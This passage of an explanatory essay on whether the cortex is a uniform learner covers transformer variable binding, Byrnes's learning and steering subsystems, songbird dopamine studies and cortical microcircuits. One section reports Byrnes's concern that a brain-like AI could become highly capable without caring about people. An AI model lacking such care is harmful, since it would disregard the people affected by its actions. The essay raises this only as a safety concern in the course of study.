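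Byrnes's example of variable binding is "You jump". A model of "you" predicts that a general noun model is active, a model of "jump" predicts a verb, and a sentence model predicts a noun followed by a verb. But "cats chase dogs" has two nouns, and something must still record which was the subject after the sentence ends. Separate models for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would do this, but the cortex would need one for every noun in every role. Byrnes's account does not explain how the binding itself happens.

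Byrnes said at the time that he had not thought deeply about binding. He later added a warning that he had written the post early in his study of neuroscience and that it contained mistakes and confusions, which he did not list. He still accepts cortical uniformity.

### What transformers change

Deep learning has made substantial progress in reasoning and language since 2014, when Marcus and colleagues could fairly say it had made little. Transformers now write text and code, and in 2026 a language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for almost 90 years, as *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes.

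A transformer stacks many layers of the same design. Each word in the input has a list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Components called attention heads compute a query for the current word, compare it with a key for each earlier word, and copy information from the words whose keys match.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer with no built-in binding circuit to trace values through 17-line programs. Given b = 8, q = b and z = q, it had to answer 8 when asked for z. The chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained other chains as distractors. At first the model guessed numbers and got about 12% right. It reached 56% by picking the number on one of the first two lines, and later passed 99.9%. By then attention heads were moving the value along the chain step by step.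 When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the starting number with that of another number, the model usually answered with the other number, which shows that it used this representation to reach its answer.

Large language models also learn to apply abstract patterns to new words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B a task that Marcus had used to argue for symbol processing in people. The model saw two examples of a pattern such as A-B-A, filled with random words, and had to complete a third example with new words. It was right 95% of the time. Attention heads in early layers marked each word by its role in the pattern, heads in middle layers predicted the next role, and heads in late layers retrieved the word that filled it. Disabling the most important heads of any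 one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling other heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were disabled.

The grids described above approximate what language models do. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted role-and-filler structures of this kind to seven language models. Replacing the models' internal states with these structures changed the models' behaviour little. When the researchers edited the states to move "clever" from subject to object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked about 90% of the time in the model they studied most closely.

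Language models also combine several methods to retrieve a fact from a text. Given the text "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model can find who loves pie by position in the list, by the partner word "pie", or by a direct pointer to "Ann". *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) reports all three methods in nine models. In lists of 20 groups, position dominated at the beginning and end, but in one model it accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle, where the other two methods mattered more.

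These results refute the claim that a uniform architecture cannot learn to bind variables. They also show that binding in these models depends on specific mechanisms, which training produced. The heads of a transformer therefore share a template and a learning rule but perform different computations. This is close to what Marcus and colleagues proposed for the cortex, except that in a transformer training, rather than molecular tags, completes the wiring.

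Two facts limit what this implies about the brain. First, attention already provides part of what Marcus asked for. Yang and colleagues note that it can compare words directly and that it separates the key used to find information from the information itself, much as a pointer does. Second, children learn language from far less data than transformers do. McCoy and colleagues suggest that learning from so little may require a built-in predisposition towards symbols. Evolution may have given the brain a predisposition that a transformer can learn because it has more data.

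*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the case for specialised circuits to today's models. It argues that attention can retrieve and recombine relations but does not by itself determine when to retrieve them, what to suppress or what to keep active. Training may also produce these abilities, as it produced binding, and experiments that alter a network's internal states could show whether it has.

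In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus still argues that neural networks learn well but generalise poorly, that symbolic systems do the reverse, and that AI should combine them. Marblestone's view of the cortex has become more open since his 2016 guess of 20 or 30 basic algorithms. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he said of a universal cortical algorithm that "we don't know" and that the cortex might be a very general prediction engine. He now suspects that researchers have neglected the many training signals that evolution may have built into the brain.

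## The view that a general learner is trained by many inborn goals

Some researchers accept that the cortex is a general learner but think that, on its own, it would not learn what an animal needs. In their view, the specific knowledge that evolved lies mostly in the signals that train the cortex. A human and a squirrel could have much the same learning algorithm, and the squirrel would learn to bury nuts because its brain rewards it for doing so.

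### Many cost functions

A cost function is a training signal that measures how badly a system is doing, and learning reduces it. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises cost functions, that these functions differ between areas and change as the animal grows up, and that the optimisation depends on specialised structures that exist before learning, such as the hippocampus for memory and the thalamus for routing signals.

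The most distinctive hypothesis is that the brain has many cost functions. One area might reduce errors in arm movements while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see, and one area could compute the training signal for another. Marblestone and colleagues argue that genes may be able to specify a cost function much more easily than the finished skill. They also argue that a learner that only looks for regularities in its input won't necessarily learn what a human needs, in the order a human needs it.

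Hands, for example, take up little of what a baby sees but matter a great deal because they show what other people are doing. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman built a computer model that learned to recognise hands without labelled pictures. It had one simple built-in detector, which responded when one moving thing set another in motion. The model treated whatever caused the movement as a probable hand, and used those examples to learn what hands look like, including hands at rest. With a crude face detector added, it could also learn where people were looking, on the assumption that faces tend to turn towards hands.

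The model did better than the crude detector that trained it because it learned cues that the detector did not use, such as the shape of a hand and its position on the body. Each cue then helped to correct the others. This shows that the method works, but not that babies use it. There is some evidence that babies start with suitable detectors, since from birth they are attracted to patterns with two dark dots above a line.

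The timing of learning can be inborn too. Indigo buntings memorise the pattern of the stars while still in the nest, long before they need it to migrate. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that human development similarly runs through a series of cost functions, each of which prepares the child for the next.

They left open how uniform the cortex is. They thought circuits in different areas might be variations on a common plan, as Marcus had proposed, and said it was far from established which abilities come from optimisation and which from wiring.

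### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes's *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering*, revised in January 2026, gives this view a more definite anatomy. It divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. The cortex and striatum, defined broadly enough to include the hippocampus and amygdala, account for about 80%, and most of the rest of the learning subsystem is the cerebellum. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Cannell had put the utility function in the amygdala, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem.

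Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that contains the tax rules. The subsystem's rules are specific to the species, and some act directly on the body while others train the learner. If the body is cold, the subsystem produces goosebumps. If the body is short of food, the subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

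This explains why the brain processes sight twice, once in the visual cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, corresponding neurons come to represent different patterns in different animals. Genes then cannot connect the neurons that detect a hawk to an escape circuit, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons those will be. An inborn reaction therefore needs a separate, inborn detector, which the superior colliculus provides.

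The steering subsystem can also change with experience. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it wins. He does not consider this learning from scratch, because the circuit works more like a counter, with perhaps one adjustable value, and enlarging the circuit would not improve it.

Byrnes also compares the size of the telencephalon, which consists mostly of cortex and striatum, across species. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The ranking fits his claim that flexible behaviour requires a large learner. But a large set of specialised circuits would also take up a lot of space, so volume alone does not show that the tissue learns from scratch.

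### How an idea comes to trigger an inborn reaction

The steering subsystem has no concepts of debt, popularity or professional reputation, yet people care about all of them. In an Asterisk magazine article about Byrnes's theory, Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He thinks the shame would come largely from the steering subsystem, although no inborn circuit could recognise an admired scientist.

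Byrnes's solution is a set of predictors that he calls thought assessors. Each learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem, such as the one that starts salivation or the one that raises the heart rate. It takes its inputs from the cortex, including the patterns of activity that represent ideas.

Suppose the assessor for salivation receives two inputs, "cracker in hand" and "sitting at the table", multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0 and, as in the one-weight unit, change by half the error times the input. On some occasions both inputs are 1 and food reaches the mouth, which triggers salivation by reflex, so the target is 1. On other occasions the person is only sitting at the table, and the target is 0. After one occasion with food, both weights are 0.5. After one without food, the table weight drops to 0.25. After one more occasion of each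 kind, in the same order, the weights are about 0.63 for the cracker and 0.19 for the table. If the two kinds of occasion keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and 0.

The assessor has found the idea that reliably comes before the reflex. From then on, holding a cracker is enough to produce the prediction, and the steering subsystem responds by starting salivation early. If no food arrives for a long time, the steering subsystem overrides the prediction and stops salivation. The assessor then learns from the override as a new target.

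The same arrangement can keep someone working towards a delayed reward. A person who is cold thinks of a sweater upstairs and goes to get it. For the first thirty seconds they are no warmer. But an assessor predicts that the plan will turn out well, and the steering subsystem relies on this prediction until the sweater is on and provides direct evidence of warmth.

The theory may also explain why exposure can cure a fear. Byrnes cites the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school until a teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared and did not return. In Byrnes's account, the assessor kept predicting danger until the steering subsystem shut down the reaction, and this correction retrained the assessor. The story fits the theory, but many other theories of learning also predict that fear fades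 when nothing bad happens.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, which helps determine whether the person keeps thinking it and acts on it. Others make more specific predictions, which are useful when the body's needs change. For example, an animal might find extremely salty water unpleasant. When it later runs short of salt, the overall assessor still predicts something bad, but another assessor predicts a salty taste. The steering subsystem can combine that prediction with the body's need for salt and make drinking the water attractive.

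### Laughter

Byrnes works out an example in *A Theory of Laughter*. Many biologists think that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and a signal that the fight is not serious makes it less likely to turn into a real one. Dogs signal play with a bow. Rats make chirps too high for people to hear when they play with other rats or when researchers tickle them.

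Byrnes proposes that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem triggers laughter if there is some evidence of danger, stronger evidence of safety, and evidence that others are present. The evidence consists of bodily signals, such as those that raise or lower the heart rate, rather than conscious beliefs. Being tickled by a friend meets all three conditions. People cannot tickle themselves, because touch they expect does not startle them. If the tickling becomes too intense, the danger signal outweighs the safety signal and the person pushes the hand away.

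This rule can stay the same for life while the situations that satisfy it change. A baby laughs at peekaboo because a face suddenly appears. An adult's assessors have learned that embarrassment, confusion or a broken taboo often comes before a raised heart rate, so words alone can supply the hint of danger. This would explain why so much laughter has little to do with jokes. When the psychologist Robert Provine studied conversations in public places, his assistants judged only 10 to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely funny.

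The anatomical evidence is mixed. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that people with laughing seizures often have damage in the hypothalamus, which fits the theory, but that many have it at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes, which are parts of the cortex. Marblestone writes that researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats, but Byrnes says that he cannot identify the neurons that follow his rule and that probably nobody has studied them yet.

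### How songbirds learn

The best evidence that animals train themselves with internal signals comes from the zebra finch. A young male memorises an adult tutor's song by about 35 days of age, then practises alone until his own song settles at about 90 days. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out that because nobody rewards him for getting it right, he must somehow construct his own reward from his memory of the tutor's song.

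The reward appears to involve dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal that an outcome was better or worse than expected. Researchers played a burst of noise over a chosen syllable while adult finches sang it, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make a mistake. Dopamine neurons connected to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia specialised for song, became less active after distorted syllables and more active after undistorted ones.

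The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a further test, in which researchers distorted one syllable half the time and another only 20% of the time. If an undistorted syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. An undistorted version is 0.5 better than expected for the first but only 0.2 better for the second. The dopamine neurons did respond more strongly to undistorted versions of the first syllable, so the signal depends on recent performance as well as on the memorised song.

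The noise was artificial, so Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine during ordinary practice. They followed six young finches from day 61 to day 100 and, for 25 syllables, calculated whether each attempt was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 had been. Dopamine in Area X rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of the syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. When higher dopamine accompanied a certain change in sound, the bird's attempts later that day tended to shift in that direction.

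Kasdin and colleagues compared each attempt with the bird's own adult song rather than the tutor's, so their results are weaker evidence that the bird compares itself with a memory. But when a bird was adding an element from the tutor's song, dopamine was higher on attempts that contained it. The recordings alone also cannot show that dopamine causes the learning. The evidence for that comes from earlier experiments on adult birds. When researchers stimulated dopamine release in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird learned to raise the syllable's pitch.

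The dopamine signal also depends on whether the male is singing alone or to a female. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, scored how differently dopamine responded to distorted and undistorted syllables. The average score was 7.4 when males sang alone and 3.4 when they sang to a female. During courtship, dopamine in Area X rose when the female called in time with the male's song, but not reliably when the researchers played recorded calls. So the same pathway can train the bird towards different goals at different times.

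Different parts of the striatum also receive different signals. When male songbirds sang alone, the response to song errors appeared in all 19 recordings from Area X but in only two of nine from another part of the striatum, whereas the signal for a drink of water appeared in both. This directly supports the hypothesis that training signals differ between regions. Fruit flies provide more support, since their roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron connect to different compartments of their main learning centre.

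Dopamine does more than grade syllables. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that as a bird learns its song, a burst of dopamine comes to mark the start. When they suppressed dopamine signalling at that moment in adults, the song gradually deteriorated.

Marblestone thinks the finch has something like a thought assessor, which learns to judge how well a sound matches the tutor's song and then trains the singing. The experiments show that an internal signal, partly dependent on the bird's own experience, guides the learning of a natural skill, but they don't show that the evaluator learns to predict a reaction of the steering subsystem, as Byrnes proposes. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (2024) identifies a route by which sound could reach the dopamine neurons, through a region of the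 forebrain next to the song circuit. That region may be a good place to look for the evaluator.

### The distribution of cell types

If evolution put most of its specific knowledge into the steering subsystem, that subsystem should be more complex than the learner. Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A general learner could work with a few cell types in a repeated pattern, while inborn rules for hunger, fear, mating and parenting probably need many specialised parts.

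This is only indirect evidence. The brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and circuits for these jobs could need many cell types without training the cortex. A small number of cell types also does not show that an area starts without useful knowledge, because counting cell types would miss the differences in wiring that Marcus and colleagues proposed.

Researchers have found groups of cells in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company, and others that control mating, aggression and parenting. These findings show that inborn circuits influence complicated social behaviour. To support the view that many inborn goals train a general learner, researchers would also have to show that these circuits train the cortex or striatum, and that learned ideas come to activate the circuits.

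### Disputed points

Thought assessors are still a hypothesis. Byrnes places most of them in the striatum and nearby parts of the amygdala, and predicts dozens of small regions there, each with its own inborn target and training signal. One study has found two groups of amygdala cells that respond in very different circumstances and connect to different targets, which is encouraging but far fewer than the dozens he predicts. Byrnes admits he has no very solid evidence either way. He also dropped one piece of evidence about the variety of dopamine signals after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him it had another explanation. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly may require large brain-mapping projects.

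Another concern is that no observation could refute the claim about learning from scratch. If a newborn does something useful, Byrnes can say that the experiment was flawed, that the baby had already learned it, perhaps in the womb, or that the brainstem was responsible. Any of these could be true, but together they make the claim hard to test through behaviour alone. He also allows for minor exceptions. The theory of laughter has a similar problem, because the terms "danger" and "safety" can be stretched to fit awkward cases. Byrnes calls this complaint "totally fair", but he still thinks the rule explains much more than he put into it.

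Byrnes's claim can still be tested by looking inside the brain. If he is right, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum never produce a useful behaviour that the animal has not learned. If researchers traced such a behaviour to the cortex and ruled out earlier learning, he would be wrong about at least that part of the cortex. If they kept finding such cases, his division between learner and teacher would no longer hold.

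Other researchers reject the division. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes lists Cosmides, Tooby, Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as opponents of the view that the cortex learns from scratch. He also includes those who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, much as engineers start a new network from the weights of an old one. O'Reilly agrees with Byrnes, and Hawkins probably would. Byrnes accepts that there are many evolved instincts, including social ones, so his dispute with the evolutionary psychologists is about whether any of that knowledge is built into the cortex.

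### Why the training signals matter for AI safety

Byrnes studies the brain because he expects engineers to eventually build AI that learns in a similar way, and he wants to know how to make it safe. The programmers of such a system would have to write its reward function, which would do the job of the steering subsystem. He argues that this function and the system's experience would together determine what the system wants. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero, and it would not develop a concern for justice on its own.

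Byrnes thinks that some inborn drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for general intelligence, at least early in training. He thinks social instincts such as compassion and guilt probably are not, since some people who seem to lack them are competent. An AI could therefore be highly capable without caring about people, and he expects this to happen unless its designers work out how to prevent it. Nobody yet knows what reward function would achieve that. Hawkins also divides the brain into a learner and an older part that supplies drives, but he does not think that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe by accident.

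## Is the cortex built the same way everywhere?

Mountcastle inferred a common function from a common structure, so his argument depends on how similar the areas of the cortex are. Cannell and Byrnes also rely on this similarity, while Marcus and colleagues expect differences that an ordinary microscope would miss. Since 1978 neuroscientists have gathered much better evidence by recording from many layers of the cortex at once, measuring gene activity and imaging the cortex at work. They have found that areas share a basic plan but differ greatly in size, proportion and strength. They disagree about whether those differences amount to different algorithms.

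### Columns and the canonical microcircuit

Neuroscientists have proposed two candidates for the cortex's repeating unit. The older one is Mountcastle's column, a distinct block of tissue that would perform the same computation wherever it occurred. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) describes three problems with this proposal that have persisted through seven decades of research.

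Columns have no visible edges. In the area for touch, cells' responses change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no borders at those points. Mountcastle later proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose cells would connect more strongly up and down than sideways. In the cat's visual cortex, however, 90% of the synapses connect with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside the minicolumn.

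Another problem is that many areas lack columns of cells with similar responses. The primary auditory area contains several maps of sound features, but many of these maps occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between species. Rats and squirrels have cells that respond to edges at a particular angle, as cats do, but these cells are not grouped into columns as they are in cats. Of the squirrel monkeys examined, 30% lacked the columns in which cells favour one eye, and others had them in only part of the primary visual area, yet their vision was intact.

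Even where columns exist, their sizes differ. Plebe (2018), in *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex*, notes that in the primary visual area the columns for one eye are about 500 micrometres wide and the columns for one angle about 100. Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using "column" as the name for a universal building block, though the word remains useful for particular structures. Hawkins's theory could still be correct if every square millimetre of cortex had the circuits to learn whole objects, with or without a border around it, but the observed columns would then be weaker evidence for it.

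The other candidate is the canonical microcircuit, a pattern of connections between types of neuron. It has no edges, so the missing borders are not evidence against it. Researchers worked it out in the cat's primary visual area by recording from inside single neurons and staining them to trace their branches. Signals from the thalamus arrive in layer IV, which passes them to layers II and III. These layers exchange signals with layer V, which then sends signals to layer VI and to structures below the cortex. The pattern includes excitatory neurons, which make the cells they connect to more active, and inhibitory neurons, which make them less active.

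This sequence is a simplification. Harris and Shepherd (2015), in *The neocortical circuit*, found evidence for much the same order in visual, touch, motor and frontal cortex, mostly in mice and rats. But every type of excitatory cell also receives signals from outside the area, and the circuit has several outputs. Signals from the thalamus can drive the large cells of layer V even without input from layers II and III. In monkeys, much of the evidence comes from visual cortex, where a flash or a picture sets off the sequence. *Neuropixels reveal laminar microcircuit organization in monkey V1 in vivo*, a more recent study, also used the primary visual area. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether the circuit is the same in all mammals.

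### What the areas share

Harris and Shepherd describe the cortex with a term from anatomy, serial homology, which means a similarity between different parts of one body. The bones of the spine, for example, share one pattern, with the same parts in the same order, but differ in size and shape and therefore in what they can do.

Harris and Shepherd's main evidence is that the same classes of neuron occur in every cortical area studied closely. Most cortical neurons are excitatory, and these fall into three broad classes. The first connects only with other parts of the cortex and nearby structures such as the striatum. The second, the large cells of layer V, sends signals to the brainstem and spinal cord. The third, made up of certain cells in layer VI, sends signals back to the thalamus. Each class has its own active genes, electrical behaviour and typical connections, and these are much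 the same from area to area. When experimenters changed the genes that determine a young neuron's class, its connections and electrical behaviour changed too. Harris and Shepherd therefore think that a neuron's class matters more than its layer, and that two areas with different layers could still have the same circuit. Outside layer IV, they found little evidence of major differences in local wiring.

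The number of neurons in a plug of cortex of a given width may also be constant across areas. Plebe describes a 1980 study that found about 110 neurons in a plug 30 micrometres wide, in almost every area and in several species. The exception was the primary visual area, with about 270. Other researchers have reported twofold or threefold variation between areas, but a 2013 recount with modern methods confirmed the constancy, though its totals were 14% lower. A constant count suggests that the areas grow in a similar way, but it is weak evidence about what their neurons compute.

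More direct evidence comes from brain waves, the rhythmic rise and fall in the combined electrical activity of many cells. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) pushed thin probes with up to 32 contacts through the layers of 14 cortical areas in five macaques, from the primary visual area to the prefrontal cortex. Fast waves, at 50 to 150 cycles a second, were strongest in layers II and III, and slower waves, at 10 to 30 cycles a second, were strongest in layers V and VI. The two were equally strong at about layer IV. The researchers confirmed this location at some sites by marking the tissue with the probe and finding the marks afterwards. The pattern also appeared in a premotor area where layer IV is barely developed.

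The pattern was not present everywhere, however. In the main set of 810 recordings, the researchers could identify it by eye in 61%, and their most flexible computer method found it in 81%. Recordings also resembled each other more within an area than between areas, so each area had its own slight variation. The pattern was very similar in macaques, marmosets and humans but less so in mice.

Mackey and colleagues published a commentary under the paper's title, *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, with a question mark added. They argue that the paper overstates how strong and how common the pattern is, and they have fundamental concerns about how the researchers analysed and interpreted the signals. Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025) replied in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*. They reanalysed 64 recordings that Mackey and colleagues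 had made in three areas and found the pattern by eye in 66% of them, about the same share as in their own data. Recordings from two other laboratories also showed it.

The reply makes it hard to dismiss the pattern as a peculiarity of one laboratory's data. But the same people first reported the pattern and did the reanalysis, and they still could not see it by eye in a third of the recordings. Similar waves might also come from the arrangement of cells alone, whatever the cells are computing, because cells of the same classes sit at the same depths in every area.

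*Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development* (Powell, Hein and colleagues, 2024) compared areas of the cortex in young ferrets 7 to 14 days before their eyes and ear canals opened. The researchers gave neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active, then filmed areas about three millimetres across. These were the primary areas for sight, hearing and touch, and two areas in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which combine information from many sources. The researchers recorded spontaneous activity, which the young brain produces by itself, so they did not need to find a suitable stimulus for each area.

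In all five areas, the activity came in bursts of bright patches, each several hundred micrometres wide. Powell and colleagues scored how regular the patches were, and the average was 0.10 or 0.11 in every area. A test for differences between the areas gave a P value of 0.993, meaning that if the areas were identical, chance alone would produce differences at least this large almost every time. The patches were 0.83 to 0.92 millimetres apart on average, again with no significant difference. Patches as much as two millimetres apart tended to light up together. Under a finer microscope, the neurons within a patch were active together, with few silent cells among them.

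The strength of the patches did differ between areas (P = 0.003). Powell and colleagues compared activity inside the patches with activity around them, and the score was 2.38 in the touch area and 3.74 in the visual area. Correlations between neighbouring neurons were also weaker in the touch area than elsewhere. With only four to six animals per area, the study could have missed other small differences.

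In a follow-up, Powell, Hein and colleagues (2025) imaged the same five areas at two later ages, around eye opening and one to two weeks afterwards (*Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas*). All five still had patches. In general, the patches became less regular, distant patches became less correlated, and the activity became more varied. The touch, hearing, prefrontal and parietal areas changed in roughly the same way, but the visual area kept its strong long-distance correlations.

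These results fit the idea that the areas start from a common state and then diverge, and count against each area having its own large-scale organisation from the start. But the measurements show only how activity spreads over millimetres, mainly in the upper layers. Circuits with different detailed connections could produce similar patches.

### Where the areas differ

The most visible difference is in layer IV, which is thick and densely packed with small cells in most sensory areas but so thin in the motor cortex that anatomists have traditionally described it as missing. Harris and Shepherd point out that cells at the expected depth in the motor cortex still carry the molecular markers of layer IV, so the layer seems to be much reduced rather than absent.

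Layer IV also works differently in different senses. In the cat's visual cortex, a layer IV cell combines signals from thalamic cells that respond to spots arranged in a line, so it responds to an edge at one angle. In the touch and hearing areas of rodents, timing matters more. The thalamus excites both layer IV cells and nearby inhibitory neurons, whose inhibition reaches the layer IV cells slightly later. A layer IV cell can fire only in the short gap between excitation and inhibition, which makes it sensitive to small differences in when its inputs arrive. Much of the variation in layer IV depends on the signals an area receives as it grows, so it may reflect the input more than the inborn design.

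Marcus and colleagues also list differences outside layer IV. Inhibitory neurons can be grouped by the proteins they contain. In the primary visual area, about 75% of them contain parvalbumin, and many of these fire very fast. In the prefrontal cortex, the most common type contains calretinin and makes up about 45% of inhibitory neurons. Prefrontal neurons connect to one another more often than neurons in the primary sensory areas do. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help the area keep information active. The main excitatory cells of the prefrontal cortex also have up to 23 times as many spines as those of the primary visual area. Spines are the small bumps on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses form, so a prefrontal cell can combine far more signals.

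Marcus and colleagues also say that connections from layer II to layer V dominate the motor cortex, while sensory areas have prominent connections upward from layer IV. Harris and Shepherd cite the same 2008 study of the motor cortex as evidence that cortical areas are alike, because the downward path from layers II and III to layer V is prominent in many areas. Both are right about the data, but whether a path found in many areas and dominant in one counts as a similarity or a difference depends on what we are comparing.

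Matsuda and colleagues (2023), in *Whole-Brain Evaluation of Cortical Microconnectomes*, compared local networks across much more of the cortex. They cut slices from 16 regions of the mouse cortex, eight on each side, and recorded the firing of hundreds of neurons at a time. They inferred a connection from one neuron to another when the first neuron's firing helped predict the second's a few milliseconds later. The frontal regions had more active neurons, a thicker cortex and stronger connections with the deep layers. Because a slice is cut off from the rest of the brain, these differences do not depend on signals arriving from elsewhere during the recording. But the connections are inferred from timing, and the researchers had only two to four mice for each region.

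The best comparison of single neurons in a primate is in *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization* (Feyerabend, Pommer and colleagues, 2026). They injected current into neurons in slices of the primary visual area and the prefrontal cortex of 51 marmosets, which are small monkeys, and measured how each cell responded. They compared 450 cells from layers I to III, sorted into excitatory cells, fast-firing inhibitory cells and other inhibitory cells. The table gives the median values for the first two groups.

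| Property | Type of cell | Visual area | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest current that makes the cell fire (picoamperes) | Excitatory | 25 | 85 |
| | Fast-firing inhibitory | 175 | 77.5 |
| Change in voltage for a given current (megaohms) | Excitatory | 464 | 205 |
| | Fast-firing inhibitory | 184 | 244 |
| Width of the electrical pulse (milliseconds) | Excitatory | 0.80 | 0.92 |
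| | Fast-firing inhibitory | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Excitatory cells were harder to set off in the prefrontal cortex than in the visual area, while fast-firing inhibitory cells were easier to set off. So both areas have both types of cell, but the balance between them differs. Feyerabend and colleagues suggest that the cells adjust to the strength of their usual input and to what the area does. But they recorded mostly from adults, so we can't tell from the results which differences were inborn and which came from use.

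Cell size may explain some of the difference. Prefrontal excitatory cells have longer branches, and a larger cell needs more current to produce the same change in voltage. Cells of similar size had similar values in both areas.

Earlier studies found that excitatory cells in the visual and frontal cortex differ much more in shape in macaques than in mice. Harris and Shepherd's case for a common circuit rests mainly on data from rodents, so it may understate how much the areas of a primate's cortex differ. But when Feyerabend and colleagues trained a computer program to sort mouse neurons into the three types, it also sorted marmoset neurons correctly 88.6% of the time, so the broad types seem to be shared even between distantly related mammals.

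### A changed setting or a different algorithm?

Harris and Shepherd suggest that cortical areas differ mainly in the number of cells of each class and the strength of their connections, and share the same classes and general pattern of wiring. If so, a supporter of cortical uniformity can treat the differences as settings, like the step size of the one-weight unit in the opening section. A critic can reply that the claim of uniformity means nothing if we call every difference a setting.

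Byrnes makes the claim more definite by proposing that two forms are versions of one algorithm if one could change smoothly into the other, with a working system at every stage. The one-weight unit passes this test because it still learns at each value as we reduce its step size from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and so on.

When a mouse runs, responses to sight in the upper layers of its visual cortex grow stronger, but responses to sound in its auditory cortex grow weaker. Yet the two areas appear to have the same wiring. In both, running excites VIP cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. VIP cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons, including SST cells, which in turn inhibit the excitatory cells. Because VIP cells reduce this inhibition, this route makes the excitatory cells more active.

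One explanation that Harris and Shepherd consider is that VIP cells also inhibit the excitatory cells directly, more strongly in one area than in the other. Some simple arithmetic shows how this could reverse the effect. Let *a* be the strength of the connection from VIP to SST cells, *b* the strength from SST to excitatory cells, and *c* the strength from VIP straight to excitatory cells. If running raises VIP activity by 1, then approximately:

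change in excitatory activity = *a* × *b* − *c*

If *a* and *b* are both 1, running raises the response by 0.8 when *c* is 0.2 and lowers it by 0.5 when *c* is 1.5. We could raise *c* gradually from 0.2 to 1.5, and the animal would be able to see or hear throughout, though running would make no difference at *c* = 1. By Byrnes's test, the visual and auditory circuits would then be versions of one algorithm. Harris and Shepherd make a similar point about electronics, where one circuit layout can strengthen or weaken a signal depending on the values of its parts.

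The example also shows that two circuits can pass the test without performing the same computation from moment to moment. Its circuits do opposite things to their input, though they share parts and a layout. That similarity is enough for Cannell, but Hawkins argues for a common computation, so a difference of setting could matter a great deal to his argument.

The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose we build a second, quite different circuit next to the first and slowly shift the work to it. The system works at every step, but the two circuits are still different. Marcus thinks cortical areas diverged in roughly this way, through copies that gradually took on new roles. To separate the two views, the test has to exclude changes that add new parts, which requires researchers to agree on what counts as a part.

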